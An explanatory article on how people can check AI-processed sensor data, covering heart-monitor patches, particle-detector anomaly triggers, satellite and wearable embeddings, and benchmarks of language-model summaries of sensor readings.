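# Human verification of AI-processed sensor and device data

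## What is being checked, and why can nobody look at all of it?

A sensor records readings of some part of the world, such as the voltage across a chest, the light from a patch of sky, or the vibration of a bearing. Many devices now produce readings faster than people can look at them, so AI systems first pick out some readings, sort them into classes, and condense the rest into a map, a score or a paragraph. The *raw data* are the readings as the sensor recorded them, before any selection, correction or interpretation. The *output* is what the AI system delivers.

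Human verification means independently checking whether a system's output matches both the raw data and what was really there. An output can match one but not the other. For example, an electrode that comes loose from the skin produces a flat line, and a system may report that line accurately even though the heart is still beating as usual.

### From a chest patch to a prescription

The Zio XT, made by the American company iRhythm, is a patch that a patient wears on the left upper chest for up to 14 days. It records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of every heartbeat. In *The technology*, NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments, lists three components of the service: the sensor, a proprietary software platform that stores, analyses and sorts the recording, and a summary report for the clinician.

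*Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* (Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that posted this patch to people aged 65 and over in England to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can come and go without symptoms and that raises the risk of stroke. Participants posted the patch back to the manufacturer, where a deep-learning algorithm sorted the recording into normal rhythm, noise and 13 kinds of abnormal rhythm. The algorithm could put forward an irregular stretch of 30 seconds or more as atrial fibrillation, which the company's technicians then reviewed. The candidate findings they reviewed did not include heartbeats that the algorithm had classified as normal. The researchers in Oxford received a report but did not read the trace again, and the participant's family doctor received a letter and decided what to do.

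*Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation*, by Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, reports that 89 (4.2%) of the 2,126 people who wore and returned a patch had atrial fibrillation on the two-week recording. Hugh Wybrew, a 90-year-old participant, says in Oxford Population Health's *Home based heart rhythm screening improves diagnosis of common heart condition* (2025) that the finding of an irregular heartbeat led to medication, which he hopes will prevent a stroke.

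The researchers also reduced how much data reached family doctors, the last people to review it. In a pilot, the doctors received the complete monitoring reports, and only 4 of the 118 had nothing abnormal. Most of the findings were of uncertain importance in people of that age, and following them up created a lot of extra work. After the pilot, doctors received the complete report only for a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, for another finding that required action, or on request. The decision is easy to defend, but it removed another layer of data from what the doctor responsible for the patient routinely sees.

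### Five obstacles to inspection

The plainest obstacle is volume. A heart beats 80,000 to 120,000 times a day, according to Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings*. At 100,000 beats a day,

100,000 × 14 = 1,400,000 beats, and 1,400,000 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 390 hours.

A person who spent one second on each heartbeat would need nearly ten 40-hour weeks to check a single patient's recording. At that pace, checking the recordings from all 2,126 patches in the Oxford trial would take about 830,000 hours, or some 460 working years, if each patch recorded for its full period.

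*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with technicians on the recordings of 14,606 patients. It describes the usual practice, in which software groups beats by shape, filters them by heart rate and plots trends, and the technician uses these aids to go through the recording. So people are comparing AI with human readings that already relied on software to decide what deserved a closer look.

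Enough money could solve the problem of volume alone. Speed is a harder problem because a check has to finish before the decision that depends on it. The Rubin Observatory in Chile takes an image of the sky every 40 seconds and can issue up to seven million alerts a night about things that have moved or changed in brightness, according to Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car, sitting on a mountain* (2026). Over a ten-hour night, that is about 190 alerts a second. If each alert took ten seconds to check, some 1,900 people would have to work without a break to keep up. In medicine, a patient can die if the check comes too late. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, wrote in its warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023) that high-risk patients need near real-time monitoring because a life-threatening heart rhythm needs prompt treatment.

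Some readings also come in a form that people cannot read. The heart monitor in the study by Johnson and colleagues took 300 samples a second, or about 363 million numbers per channel over 14 days. A cardiologist cannot read those numbers, but can read the curve that software draws from them. The ECG is an easier case than most, because doctors had learned to read the curve long before AI. Paul Humphreys noted in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008) that the outputs of radio telescopes and scanning tunnelling microscopes need processing by other instruments before they mean anything to the human senses. Anyone who checks an AI system's label against such a curve or image is relying on the instruments and software that produced it.

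Deletion is the one obstacle to checking that later effort cannot overcome, because the evidence no longer exists. A particle detector registers far more collisions than anyone could store, so a *trigger*, an automatic rule or model that decides immediately which readings to keep, discards most of them.

Lastly, the data may be readable but held by someone else. Medicalgorithmics, the company that makes the AI model, keeps the recordings from the study by Johnson and colleagues in controlled storage. Outsiders who want to review the results may apply to see the recordings for a fee and can expect an answer within two months, but requests with a commercial interest will be rejected. Privacy is a legitimate reason for such terms, but they leave the company in control of the evidence about its own system. Sometimes even the company holding the data cannot access it. The FDA found that when a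 patient's registration was incomplete, iRhythm's system kept collecting the ECG but nobody could read it. iRhythm had known of the problem since at least 2017. Inspectors confirmed 39 cases, and the inaccessible data included significant abnormal rhythms that a doctor should have been told about.

### Misses and false alarms

A system that reports events can make two kinds of error. A *miss* (false negative) is a real event that it fails to report, and a *false alarm* (false positive) is a report of an event that was not real. To identify either error, a checker needs a *reference label*, which is the best available judgement of what was really there. The figures below are invented, with a share of real cases close to that in the Oxford trial.

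| 10,000 recordings | Event present (reference label) | Event absent (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports an event | 380 correct reports | 480 false alarms | 860 |
| System reports nothing | 20 misses | 9,120 correct silences | 9,140 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases in which the event is present, here 400 in 10,000, or 4%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the system reports, here 380 in 400, or 95%.

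A doctor at the end of the chain who opens every report of an event will see all 480 false alarms, which are a nuisance and may lead to needless tests. The 20 misses are among the 9,140 recordings that nobody has a reason to open, about one in every 457. After years of reviewing reports, the doctor would know the system's false alarms very well but would have learned nothing about its misses, and could mistake this experience for knowledge of the system as a whole.

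The difference grows when events are rarer. If the prevalence falls to 0.4% and the system behaves exactly as before, there are 38 correct reports and 498 false alarms, so only about 7% of reports are right, down from 44%. The two misses are among the 9,464 recordings the system did not report. Rarity also makes a useless system look accurate. At the original prevalence of 4%, a device that never reported anything would classify 96% of recordings correctly, with a sensitivity of zero. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the prevalence and the sensitivity.

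The reference label is a judgement, and experts differ. Wijesurendra and colleagues recount that when the developers of iRhythm's algorithm tested it against labels that cardiologists had agreed on, it scored 0.837 on a scale that combines sensitivity with the share of reports that are correct. The average individual cardiologist scored 0.780 against the same labels. A checker who relies on one cardiologist's opinion will therefore mark some good outputs wrong and some bad ones right.

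An abnormal rhythm can also be missed for reasons other than an error by the algorithm. iRhythm also sells the Zio AT, a monitor that transmits events while the patient is still wearing it. The FDA found that it stopped transmitting after 100 events triggered by the patient or 500 detected automatically. In some cases a serious abnormal rhythm came after the limit, and the prescribing doctor learned of it only from the final report. The complaints that inspectors reviewed included two deaths, though transmission might not have prevented them. The instructions for doctors did not explain the limit, and FDA inspectors noted that the device did not alert patients when it reached it. The patients' manual said that a working device neither flashes nor makes a noise, so patients could not tell from its silence whether it was working or had stopped transmitting. Doctors did get a small alert on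 the report when the device neared or reached the limit, but no explanation of what the alert meant or what to do about it. The FDA has since cleared a revised version (FDA, 2024), and MedTech Dive reported that the device had stayed on the market.

### Opacity

If all five obstacles were removed, a cardiologist would have the whole recording, clearly drawn, and unlimited time to read it. The cardiologist could then say whether a stretch of trace showed atrial fibrillation, but not how the algorithm had reached its answer. This is usually called *opacity*, and most later writers start from the definition Humphreys gave for computer simulations. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter to whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X could not possibly know them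 all, given the kind of creature X is.

Opacity in the weaker sense depends on who is looking and when, so it can disappear if the person learns more or someone finds a simpler method. The stronger sense covers computations so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them. Humphreys's definition extends readily to heart monitors. The model that Johnson and colleagues tested combines the results of six neural networks to classify each heartbeat, and a 14-day recording contains 1.4 million heartbeats.

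Humphreys points out that philosophers have long disputed whether people need to know the inner workings of a scientific instrument, and the same question arises for someone checking an AI system. People trusted thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, and a checker seems able to measure how often a system errs by comparing its outputs with reference labels, without knowing its inner steps. But the comparison covers only the conditions tested, and understanding the inner steps would help to predict what happens with a new electrode or a different group of patients.

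Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definition is too narrow and proposes to treat opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. Including understanding matters because a person might have a list of every step and still not see why the steps produce the result. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to attributing opacity to the observer. On this view, some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from a lack of skill or from human limits, so a more capable observer would not remove it.

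For practical purposes the most useful division is that of Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, who wrote about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems. Burrell separates three sources of opacity:

- deliberate secrecy on the part of a company or a state;
- technical illiteracy, where the information is open but the person cannot read it;
- the character of machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they have to run to be useful.

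Secrecy, technical illiteracy and scale all make the heart patch hard to check. iRhythm's algorithm is proprietary, few family doctors could understand its code, and an engineer with full access could not follow every operation behind one report. A court or a contract can end secrecy, and training or a hired expert can make up for illiteracy, but these remedies do little about scale.

### Three kinds of checking

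"Checking" an AI system can mean any of three tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

Checking one output means finding out whether a particular patient's report is right, which requires the relevant raw data and someone competent to read it. This may take minutes for a flagged episode, but checking a report of no episode requires reading the whole recording.

Checking a system's error rate means measuring how often it is wrong across many cases. This requires reference labels for a suitable selection of cases, including some where the system reported nothing, because a selection drawn only from its reports leaves out the bottom row of the table. Even a good error rate doesn't show whether the system is right about a particular patient, since a system with 95% sensitivity still misses one real case in twenty.

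Auditing a past decision means reconstructing what the sensor recorded, which version of the software processed it, who saw the result and what they did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. It distinguishes *auditability*, a system's capacity to be audited, from transparency and explainability. Good records can make an opaque system auditable, and even a simple system may be impossible to audit without them.

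iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints from March 2019 to August 2022 to see which it should have reported to the FDA, and filed 13 reports as a result. The FDA then identified two more complaints that the company should also have reported, and asked why the review had missed them.

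## What is lost before a person sees anything?

iRhythm could go back over more than three years of complaints because it had kept them. Sensor readings often do not last as long. Several steps lie between a sensor and a person, each of them makes the data smaller, and anyone who doubts the output can go back only to the earliest version that somebody stored.

### Six ways to make data smaller

Few systems use all six of the steps below, and some repeat a step or change the order.

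| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Can the loss be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A continuous signal | Readings at fixed intervals | No, because nothing recorded the time between readings |
| Filtering | All the readings | Readings without noise and suspect values | Only if someone kept the unfiltered readings |
| Trigger | Full readings for a brief moment | The same readings, or nothing | Not for the moments it rejects |
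| Compression | Stored readings | A smaller file | Completely for some methods, approximately for others |
| Event detection | A series of readings | Labels and times, such as steps or heartbeats | Only if someone kept the readings |
| Learned representation | Readings, images or figures derived from them | A list of numbers | Approximately at best, unless the source still exists |

Sampling can add false patterns as well as lose real ones. The heart monitor that takes 300 samples a second can represent only patterns that repeat fewer than 150 times a second, half its sampling rate. Unless the electronics remove faster patterns beforehand, they appear in the recording as slower patterns that never existed. Gaps between satellite images can last for days. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that photograph the land, passes over a point on the equator every five days (El Moussaoui, El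 Hachimi and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*). It takes no image of a flood that rises and drains between two passes.

El Moussaoui and colleagues filtered the satellite images they used to map farmland in Morocco. They excluded Sentinel-2 images in which clouds covered 30% or more of the pixels. They also smoothed the grainy noise in radar images by adjusting each pixel based on its neighbours, which can blur small features. Anyone who distrusts these choices can get the original images from a public archive and filter them differently.

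People who wear a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch have no such archive. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google reduces the readings from these watches. An algorithm calculates the heart rate every second from an optical sensor, then averages it over each minute. A heart that beats at 70 beats per minute for 50 seconds and 130 for the other ten has the same average, 80, as a heart that stays at 80 throughout. Two measures of how much the heartbeat varies leave out the shortest and longest 5% of the gaps between beats. This removes noise, but it can also remove the extreme gaps produced by early or skipped beats. Other algorithms use wrist movements to count steps, and wrist movements and pulse together to calculate the seconds spent in each stage of sleep.

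Each minute of data becomes 34 numbers, or 48,960 a day. Google does not keep the raw data, because keeping it would use up battery and storage. That is sensible for a small device, but the raw data cannot be recovered later. A sleep researcher who suspects that the algorithm mistook lying still for sleeping can check only the minute-by-minute figures.

### Forty million crossings a second

At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the losses are far larger and happen within microseconds. Bunches of protons cross in its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) up to 40 million times a second. Each crossing produces dozens of collisions, which the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), one of the four main detectors, registers together through nearly 100 million channels.

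*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes how CMS selects which crossings to store. The Level-1 trigger, which runs on specially programmed chips, has about 4 microseconds to decide whether to keep each crossing, and it reduces 40 million crossings a second to about 100,000. Software on a large group of processors then reduces these to about 1,000 a second for storage. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) gives the final figure as a few thousand. CMS therefore keeps about one crossing in every 10,000 to 40,000 and permanently deletes the rest.

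Until recently, every Level-1 rule described something that physicists already wanted to see, such as a very energetic particle or a specific combination of particles. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) counts 141 of these rules, and a crossing passes if it satisfies any one of them. A crossing that produced a particle nobody had predicted might satisfy none, and its data would then be lost before anyone saw it.

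CMS therefore added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which select crossings for being unusual. Both rely on an *autoencoder*, a neural network in two halves. The encoder condenses the input into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Training adjusts both halves until they rebuild ordinary crossings well. An unfamiliar crossing comes out badly rebuilt, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score. If the input consists of the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and the decoder returns x₁′, x₂′ and so on, then

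score = (x₁ − x₁′)² + (x₂ − x₂′)² + …

and the trigger keeps the crossing if the score is above a threshold.

In 2024 neither AXOL1TL nor CICADA had the time or chip space to run a full autoencoder, so each used a shortcut. AXOL1TL takes up to 19 objects that the trigger has already reconstructed: ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, four muons, and the energy that seems to be missing. Its encoder turns them into eight numbers, which training pulls towards zero, and the chip added up their squares to get a score. With invented values, an ordinary crossing might give 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and five zeros, for a score of 0.14. A strange one might give 3, −2, 1 and five zeros, for a score of 14. CICADA uses data from the calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles by absorbing them. It groups 4,032 readings into a coarse image of 18 × 14 regions, and a small network estimates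 the error that a larger autoencoder would have made.

The two detectors take 50 to 80 nanoseconds to produce an answer. To work that fast, they must use a very simplified version of each crossing, so anything unusual that appears only in the finer readings cannot raise the score.

Physics doesn't fix the threshold, either. CMS ran the detectors at several settings, from very loose to very tight, and used the rate of selected crossings to keep them under control. In the early running that Gandrakota describes, CMS stored crossings above AXOL1TL's middle threshold with minimal information and fully reconstructed only those above the tightest one, so some crossings passed the trigger but lost most of their detail afterwards.

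During 2024 the two detectors selected more than four billion crossings for permanent storage. More than four-fifths of them would have passed other Level-1 rules anyway, but almost 740 million satisfied none of those rules and would otherwise have been discarded. The LHC produces four billion crossings in 100 seconds and 740 million in less than 19. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the additional crossings account for less than 1% of the total Level-1 rate. Nobody knows yet whether they contain anything new. CMS's article *Should we look elsewhere for new physics?* (November 2026) reports that searches are under way.

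### Checking a choice that nobody can reverse

CMS also keeps a small stream of randomly chosen crossings. Physicists call this *zero bias* data because the selection favours no kind of physics (*Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2025). Both anomaly detectors were trained on half of the zero bias data from 2023 and tested on the other half. Because these crossings are chosen at random, they are a fair sample of what the trigger normally deletes. They show how the detectors' scores are distributed, how often each detector would select a crossing, and how many of those selections the other rules would have missed.

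For rare processes, however, a random sample is almost useless. If something happens once in a billion crossings, a random sample of ten million will contain 0.01 examples on average. CMS physicists therefore also use simulations to estimate what is missed. Gandrakota reports that AXOL1TL, selecting 1,000 crossings a second, would raise by 46% the share of one exotic Higgs boson decay that Level-1 catches. This is good evidence about that decay, but detectors like AXOL1TL are meant to catch processes nobody has thought of, which can't be simulated.

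Before AXOL1TL affected what CMS kept, it ran in a *test crate*. *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger* (2025) describes this as a copy of the trigger hardware that receives the same live data but does not affect what the detector records. Summers, in *Realtime Anomaly Detection with the CMS Level-1 Global Trigger Test Crate*, reports on the trial in 2023. The crate recorded its keep-or-reject decisions, and the physicists later recomputed the scores in software that imitates the chip. The crate's decisions agreed with the software's results in 99% of cases.

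That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which crossings it covers. A trigger rejects nearly everything, so two programs could agree on 99% of crossings without agreeing on any worth keeping. It is more reassuring that the disagreements clustered around the thresholds, where a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change the decision. But even perfect agreement would show only that the chip calculates the score as its designers intended, not that high scores pick out the right crossings.

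Known particles provide a test of the score. The J/psi and the Z boson can each decay into a pair of muons whose combined mass falls close to a characteristic value. AXOL1TL had no information about either particle and does not calculate masses, yet both appear as clear mass peaks in the crossings it selected. The Z boson, which is heavier and rarer, stands out more strongly than in the zero bias data, as one would hope if the score favors unusual crossings.

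ALICE, another of the four detectors, uses a similar test for compression. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) describes a neural network that deletes up to 18% of the signal clusters in ALICE's tracking chamber because they probably do not belong to a particle's track. The mass peaks of three known particles looked the same after the deletion. Vami describes a harder test, which CMS carried out on stored data with a different method. Physicists gave a classifier no labels for the top quark, but it still isolated the particle. They could then measure the top quark's mass, about 173 GeV, and other properties from the crossings the classifier had marked as most unusual. Tests with known particles can expose a selection that has gone badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it will keep a particle that behaves unlike any known one.

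Passing these tests once is not enough, because conditions in the collider change. The anomaly detectors learned what is ordinary from data taken under particular conditions. When the beams become more crowded or the detector's response changes, the scores of ordinary crossings change too. This is *drift*, a change over time in the sensors, the surroundings or the model that makes earlier checks less informative. The CMS Collaboration's answer is continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. Agrawal (2026) writes in *Detecting and Adapting to Distribution Shift in Real-Time Anomaly Triggers* that there is no standard way to check in real time whether the calibration of such a trigger still holds. Agrawal proposes tracking the scores together with the crowding of the beams, and correcting the thresholds using zero bias data. So far the proposal has been tested on public data with simulated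 drift, not on a running detector.

Retraining also changes what counts as unusual. Giacalone reports that the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, scores crossings by the squared reconstruction error instead of the eight encoder numbers, and that a sixth version is in development. A physicist who finds different kinds of unusual crossings in the 2024 and 2025 data needs to know which version selected them, because the difference may come from the software.

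Finally, both detectors give higher scores to busy crossings, with many particles, a lot of energy or a lot of missing energy. The CMS Collaboration concedes that the older rules typically catch these already. The highest-scoring crossing that Summers shows from the 2023 trial had seven jets, one muon and 75 collision points, an unusually high number. It may have scored high mainly because it was crowded. A quiet crossing with one strange feature would probably get a low score and be discarded. Still, many of the crossings that only the new detectors selected fall below the energy thresholds of the older rules, so the detectors do select data that CMS used to throw away. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, is introducing its own anomaly trigger cautiously, with the first stage selecting one crossing a second against a target of 500.

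### Number vectors that people cannot read

Unlike a trigger, which deletes most crossings but leaves the rest in a form physicists can read, a *learned representation* keeps something of every recording in a form nobody can read. To make one, a model turns a long recording or a stack of images into a *vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Training determines how each number depends on the input, and nobody gives the numbers names or units.

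Google's AlphaEarth Foundations does this for the Earth's land surface. It condenses optical images, radar and other measurements into 64 numbers for each 10-by-10-metre cell and each year. Even for a cell in a wheat field, none of these numbers stands for wheat. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues report in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) that they store each number in one byte instead of four, with a negligible effect on performance. A square kilometre, or 10,000 cells, takes up 640,000 bytes.

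People cannot check the vectors by looking at them, so developers test how well the vectors predict known labels. They leave the model unchanged, fit a simple classifier to the vectors of a limited number of places with reference labels, and count how often it labels other places correctly. Brown and colleagues ran 15 such tests on 11 public datasets, including crops, land use, tree types and evaporation. With the largest training sets, of at most 300 examples per class, the vectors gave errors about 24% smaller on average than the next-best method. With one example per class, the advantage shrank to about 4%.

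The vectors did less well at showing that a place had changed, which matters to anyone looking for illegal logging. The classifier detected changes in land use with a balanced accuracy of 79.3% (the average of its accuracy on changed and unchanged places, so guessing would give 50%). Without labelled examples, AlphaEarth scored 71.4% and a general-purpose image model scored 72.9%.

El Moussaoui and colleagues tested AlphaEarth on fields that survey teams had visited. They classified land use with an accuracy of 0.91 using its vectors and 0.93 using a series of ordinary satellite measurements, which took much more work to prepare. They then drew complete maps from three kinds of input, and all three maps had an overall accuracy of 0.85 or 0.86. Yet trees covered 14.57% of the map based on ordinary surface reflectance and 29.79% of the one based on AlphaEarth. At least one of these maps is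 badly wrong about trees, and the accuracy figures don't show which. A planner who had only one of the maps and its accuracy figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Other tests have also had mixed results. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) reviews work on American farmland in which models of this kind had trouble with regions they had not been trained on. It also reviews a study of plant biomass in which simple combinations of colour bands did better than AlphaEarth.

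Researchers have tried to find out what the 64 numbers mean. El Moussaoui and colleagues found that one of them, A49, tracks the greenness of vegetation with a rank correlation of about 0.72, which leaves roughly half the variation in rank unexplained. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) links some of the numbers to a single type of land cover and others to several. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) reports that links between the numbers and the environment in the continental United States stayed stable over seven years. *NeurEO* (2026) finds that fewer than ten independent dimensions are enough to describe a varied set of places in the United Kingdom, so a local checker may have less to decipher than 64 numbers would suggest.

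*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason for caution about all such interpretations. The study used a second network to break the vectors down into features that the researchers hoped people would recognise. But the researchers could not distinguish the trained network from one with a random, untrained decoder by counting how many features matched a known concept. Finding a number that rises and falls with forest cover is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that anyone has understood the vector.

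SensorFM is Google's equivalent for watches. It takes in a day of the one-minute figures described above. Narayanswamy and colleagues trained it on data from five million people by hiding parts of the record and having the model fill them in. They then used its vectors to predict 35 facts about 13,985 other people, including age, diabetes and symptoms of depression. A simple model using the vectors predicted 34 of the 35 better than one using hand-designed features.

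SensorFM beat a model that used only demographic details, such as age and weight, on 24 of 30 tasks. On the other six, the watch was no better than a short questionnaire. Some of the reference labels are also weak. Many come from participants' reports of their own health, and in the test for cardiovascular disease, only about 35 of the 1,524 people (2.3%) reported a diagnosis.

Filling in hidden parts of a record doesn't reliably undo the loss, because SensorFM fills them with what is likely, given the rest of the day and other people's habits. If the wearer fainted during a missing hour, the estimate is unlikely to show it. When the researchers removed an hour from a day's record, SensorFM estimated the day's steps with 99.7% accuracy. But an hour is only about 4% of a day, so leaving the gap empty would still count about 96% of the steps on average.

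How well a sceptic can check a doubtful vector depends on what evidence still exists. Someone checking an AlphaEarth vector can look at satellite images in public archives and often visit the field itself. For a SensorFM vector, there are only one-minute figures, and Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge that these lack the changes from one heartbeat to the next and any movement shorter than a second. The researchers also had a language model write health summaries from SensorFM's predictions, so a reader of those summaries is one step further from the sensor.

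## Can a written summary of sensor data be checked?

A written summary makes many claims, whereas a label such as "atrial fibrillation" makes only one, which a checker can mark right or wrong. Most of the claims in a summary may be right while one gives the wrong time and another gives a reason that no sensor could have recorded. The summary may also leave out the one event that mattered. In the summaries based on SensorFM, the language model starts from another model's predictions. Other systems give it the sensor readings or something computed from them. The type of input affects which errors a checker should expect.

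### Four ways to give readings to a language model

| Route | What the model receives | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Every reading, written out as text | Wrong sums and averages, overlooked readings |
| Computed statistics | Averages, extremes and warning flags from ordinary software | Loss of whatever the statistics leave out |
| Plots | Images of charts | Misread values, events too short to see |
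| Code or tools | Results of calculations or searches that the model requests | A correct calculation on the wrong dates or the wrong measurement |

A model given raw numbers has to do all the arithmetic itself. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, created 45 days of records for each of ten invented people, so they knew the right answers. One person had a watch and a phone that counted many of the same steps. When the researchers asked how many steps this person had taken the day before, the model gpt-oss-120b added the two devices' counts and answered 11,405 instead of 7,409. It made the same mistake when it fetched the figures with a tool, so access to tools alone does not prevent the error.

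A person checking a summary can use computed statistics instead of doing the arithmetic, but a mean, a minimum and a maximum do not show when a reading peaked or how long it stayed high. A plot shows both, but only as finely as its resolution allows. If a chart of one day is 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers about 86 seconds, so two events a minute apart may look like one.

Summaries produced by running code are the easiest to check, because anyone with the data can rerun the calculation. But the code can still calculate something other than what the user asked for. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which their own system should have looked for a trend in resting heart rate over 28 days. It used 54 days instead and reported a steady heart rate, although the 28-day figures showed a rise.

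A written summary can have three kinds of error, and each needs a different check. An *omission* is something the summary leaves out, and finding it takes a separate list of what happened. An *invention* is a statement that has no basis in the readings or contradicts them, and a checker can usually expose it by looking up the relevant reading. *Overreach* is a claim that goes beyond what a correct reading supports, for example that stress caused a short night's sleep. The summary has the hours of sleep right, so looking them up will not show whether stress was the cause.

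### Events that the summary leaves out

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions using a public dataset on 56 people with dementia. Devices recorded their heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, sleep and movement between rooms. The researchers set aside 100 patient-days for the test, and language models wrote a summary of each day for a doctor.

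To find out what each summary should have mentioned, the researchers applied fixed rules to the readings. A heart rate below 50 or above 90 beats per minute counted as an abnormality, as did a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) outside 90 to 140 mmHg. If the value stayed out of range for at least 30 minutes, the rules added a second fact about its duration. A summary got credit for an abnormality if it named the vital sign and called it abnormal. For each summary,

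recall = facts on the list that the summary mentions ÷ all facts on the list.

This is sensitivity applied to text.

The number before the "B" in each model name below is how many billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts, the model has. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each summary from 1 to 5 on how clear and professional it sounded.

| Input | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall | Clarity |
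|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 3.27 |
| Raw numbers | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% | 1.70 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 1.79 |
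| Plots | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 2.71 |

Llama-3-8B's summaries scored 4.00 for clarity both when they missed every abnormality and when they reported a third of them. Its summaries from raw numbers also scored higher than Gemini's summaries from plots on two standard automatic measures of whether a text agrees with its source. A doctor who judged these summaries by how well they read would have trusted summaries that missed abnormalities.

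The gap between 0% and 45.7% is weaker evidence for plots than it looks, because several things changed at once. Gemini-2.5-Pro is much more capable than the other four models. The researchers also drew the thresholds on its charts and told it to use the fixed sentences that the scoring checked for, such as one stating that a vital sign "was Abnormally High". The instructions for raw numbers gave no thresholds, so those models had to infer what counted as abnormal. The duration scores are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that the test contained only a few sustained abnormalities.

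The results for statistics are more worrying. The best of the four models left out nearly two-thirds of the abnormalities, even though the input already contained flags for abnormal values and the instructions listed the normal ranges.

All these models are old or small by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones read numbers far better. Kodathala and colleagues asked nine models 100 questions about their invented people, with all 45 days of daily figures in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98% correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 96%, while the older Llama-3.3-70B managed 63%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 82%, mainly because it often reached its output limit before answering. So some language models can now do arithmetic on sensor readings. But each question specified what to look for, such as total steps over seven days. A model writing a summary must choose what to mention, and good results on direct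 questions do not show that it will choose well.

### Reasons that no sensor recorded

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied overreach in explanations of unusual days. They used three datasets from phones and other devices that tracked American college students for between one term and several years. A day counted as unusual if the student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. The researchers chose 829 such days and had Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano explain each one.

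Each model received three versions of the evidence. The first contained only activity, sleep and mood over three days. The second added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the third added context such as location, the academic calendar or deadlines. The models explained each version under two sets of instructions. One was only to suggest what might have caused the unusual day. The other was to stay within the evidence, point out missing data and separate observation from inference. This produced 18 explanations for each day, or 14,922 in all.

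Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about every explanation, such as whether it named a cause that the evidence did not support or inferred a state of mind. The overreach score is the number of yes answers divided by 16. An explanation that confidently attributed a bad night to exam stress might get a yes for the unsupported cause, the state of mind and the excessive certainty, and so score 3 ÷ 16, or about 0.19.

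With the simple instructions, average scores in the three datasets were 0.168, 0.139 and 0.142, or a little over two yes answers per explanation. The models almost never put events in the wrong order. They typically described the unusual day correctly and then supplied a cause.

More context did not reliably raise the score. In StudentLife, the dataset with the most detail about each student's courses and deadlines, the score stayed at about 0.17 however much context the models had. With more context, the average score fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in the second dataset and from 0.165 to 0.102 in the third. In both, Llama's scores dropped to almost zero, while GPT-5-nano's rose slightly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can help a model write a more convincing story without providing evidence that the story is true. For example, a deadline the day after a short night could look like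 the cause of the lost sleep even if it had nothing to do with it.

The stricter instructions cut the average score by about 40%. GPT-5-nano's score fell by around 60% and Qwen's by 6% to 18%, while Llama's rose in some conditions where it had been very low. Cautious wording did not always solve the problem, since "may suggest stress" still introduces the idea of stress when nothing in the record supports it.

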